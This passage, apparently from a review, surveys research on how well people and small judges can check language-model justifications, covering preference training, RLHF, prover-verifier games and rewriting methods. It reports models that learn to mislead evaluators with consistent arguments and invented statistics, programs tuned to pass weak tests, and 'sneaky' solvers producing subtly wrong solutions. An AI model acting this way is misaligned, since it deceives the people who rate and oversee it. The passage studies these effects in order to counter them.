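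The effect of preference training is more worrying. In all eight comparisons, it made the judges better at confirming right answers, by 1 to 12 points, and worse at catching wrong ones, by 2 to 8 points. This looks at least partly like a greater tendency to accept any answer, which signal detection theory calls a criterion shift. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent and so removes the cues that would reveal errors.

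Another possible explanation is that preference training removed mostly the obvious mistakes, which would make the remaining ones harder to catch even if the writing hadn't changed. Tulu made about 68 mistakes on the 200 grade-school problems before the training and about 36 after it. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the drop from 71.7% to 60.2% is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers.

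Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower balanced scores. On academic multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3 was right 83.3% of the time and OLMo 2 only 56.3%, but DeepSeek-V3's balanced score was 0.563 and OLMo 2's was 0.654. When the judges had accepted a wrong answer without a justification, DeepSeek-V3's justification exposed the error 5% of the time, compared with 48% for OLMo 2's. However, the judges were small models that would probably make most of the same mistakes as DeepSeek-V3.

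The pattern also has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick solved 90.3% of the competition maths problems and had the highest balanced score on them, 0.833. The balanced score is nearly meaningless for a model that makes very few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 solved 98.5% of the same 200 problems, so half of its score depends on three mistakes.

Choosing among several finished responses didn't solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues tried nine ways of picking one response from five, such as taking the shortest, the one with the most steps or the one the model was most confident in, but none consistently raised verifiability. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the response it considered most likely correct, its accuracy on competition maths rose by 4 points but its balanced score fell by 0.05.

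### Human feedback that rewards persuasion

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects wrong answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

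In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after the training. The table shows the changes in the shares of all responses and of wrong responses that they approved.

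| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Predicted verdicts on arguments like these | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

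The share of correct responses barely changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong option might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some supported the wrong option with invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

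A later review of the code weakened the claim that ordinary training has these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model in the passage task received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The language model received drastically shortened passages, 86 to 88% of which didn't contain enough information to settle the question, according to GPT-4o. The language model was right about half the time before and after training, no better than guessing between two options.

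Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the one that used chatbot preferences, and did not test the new models on people. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept their other changes, the model did little better than guessing. Even then, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result seems to depend on details of the setup. The original study's first author defended leaving out the full passage by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

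The experiment by Wen and colleagues is still good evidence about what happens when raters can't check an answer. Their evaluators accepted many more wrong answers. They had the passages, but a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read. When collecting ratings of justifications, developers can avoid much of this problem by giving raters the relevant facts and enough time to use them. Developers should also give the reward model everything the raters saw.

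### Training against a weaker checker

The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed while the language models learned to score well on them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained the scoring model too. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large solver and a small checker. The checker had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the solver. Each round of their method has three steps.

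1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original solver and from every earlier round.
2. The solver practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the checker scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the checker scores highly.
3. Both models go back to their starting state, and the solver's new solutions join the checker's training examples.

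The checker therefore trains on the tricks that fooled its predecessor. Over the rounds, the solver needed more and more training to find an incorrect solution that scored as well as a correct one. Its early incorrect solutions were full of obvious mistakes, but later ones could be subtle. In one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, so the flatmates buy four gallons and pay $100 each. The only mistake is the division, which should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75.

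Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small checker can judge are also easier for people to judge. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution. The first solver they tested had trained only on getting the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The contractors became slower and less accurate. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. With the helpful solver, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they judged those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful solver was also considerably more accurate than the starting model.

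The known answers seem essential. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver for the checker's score whether or not the answer was right. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the solver's answers were correct. Retraining made the checker harder to fool, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgements. The checker's size also matters. Training became unstable when the checker was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, and a checker as large as the solver did not become harder to fool.

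This is the best evidence so far that training can make justifications easier to check, but the problems were easy and the contractors were hurried. The contractors also only judged whether solutions were correct, and nobody tested whether they could solve a similar problem afterwards.

The method also lowers the solver's accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the drop in the original experiment at 20 percentage points, from 80% without the checker to 60% with it. Kim and Lee built a system that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, in which one model finds the answer and another turns its working into a readable justification. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution without changing the answer,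 and trains against a checker and a sneaky version of itself that argues for wrong answers.

Kim and Lee tested the idea with a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on 1,024 problems. The model solved 9.6% of them before training and 57.0% after training for correctness alone, but only 22.3% after training with a checker in the original way. The translator's versions of the solver's work were correct 56.9% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the 22.3% may be low partly because the model trained with a checker had no room to reason before writing its solution.

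It's less clear that the translations help anyone. Kim and Lee did not test them on people, and report only that they became shorter and more structured. The reward also does less than it seems to do to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the checker scores above average loses points in proportion to its score, but with four translations per problem, this penalty can never exceed about 1.7. A translation that scores below average loses a flat 2 points, so the translator does better by scoring above average even when the answer is wrong.

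### Rewriting the justification afterwards

Rewriting a justification takes fewer resources than retraining the model, because it changes only the text and not the answer. Zhu and colleagues tried five kinds of rewriting on justifications from three small models. Three kinds changed only the style, by making the wording more formal, numbering the steps or shortening the text. The table gives the change in the balanced score, averaged over the three models.

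| Rewriting | Competition maths | Grade-school maths | Academic questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | +0.017 | −0.026 | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| Numbered steps | +0.011 | −0.031 | +0.017 | +0.007 |
| Shorter text | +0.002 | −0.066 | +0.015 | +0.006 |
| Comparison with other samples | +0.042 | +0.053 | +0.014 | −0.030 |
| Outside fact check | Not tested | Not tested | +0.066 | +0.044 |

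Restyling lowered the score on grade-school maths for every model. Shortening lowered it the most, and for all three models the judges then caught fewer of the wrong answers they had initially accepted. A shorter text probably gives judges fewer calculations to check, which is a reason to be cautious about the short translations that Kim and Lee describe.

Hedging, or rewording the least confident justifications to sound uncertain, also barely helped under any of the three confidence measures Zhu and colleagues used. In most settings, the best choice was to hedge all of the justifications or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence often did not track their mistakes; if it had, hedging only some of the justifications would have worked better.

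**Comparing samples.** In the first method that worked, a model compares the justification with several other attempts at the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible. If most other attempts at the paint problem divided 1,150 by 400 and got 2.875, the model would add a warning about the 3.25 to the solution. This method raised the score for all three models on both sets of maths problems.

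The method didn't work reliably for factual questions. Attempts at a calculation tend to go wrong in different places, but a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in every attempt, and the agreement between samples makes the myth look well supported. On questions about common misconceptions, the method reduced the share of Tulu's errors that were exposed from 42% to under 20%, again counting only wrong answers that the judges had initially accepted.

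**Checking facts.** For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model lists the claims in its justification, Sonnet marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the small model rewrites the text with a visible note beside every doubtful claim. The score rose for all three models on both sets of factual questions.

The notes help a reader reject an answer, but they don't necessarily show her why the right answer is right. A developer with access to a stronger model could also have it answer the question directly, so the method makes most sense where the outside check is a database or a person. For Llama 3.1 8B on academic questions, the notes raised the share of errors exposed from 29% to 51%, so the judges still accepted about half of the wrong answers that had looked right to them at first.
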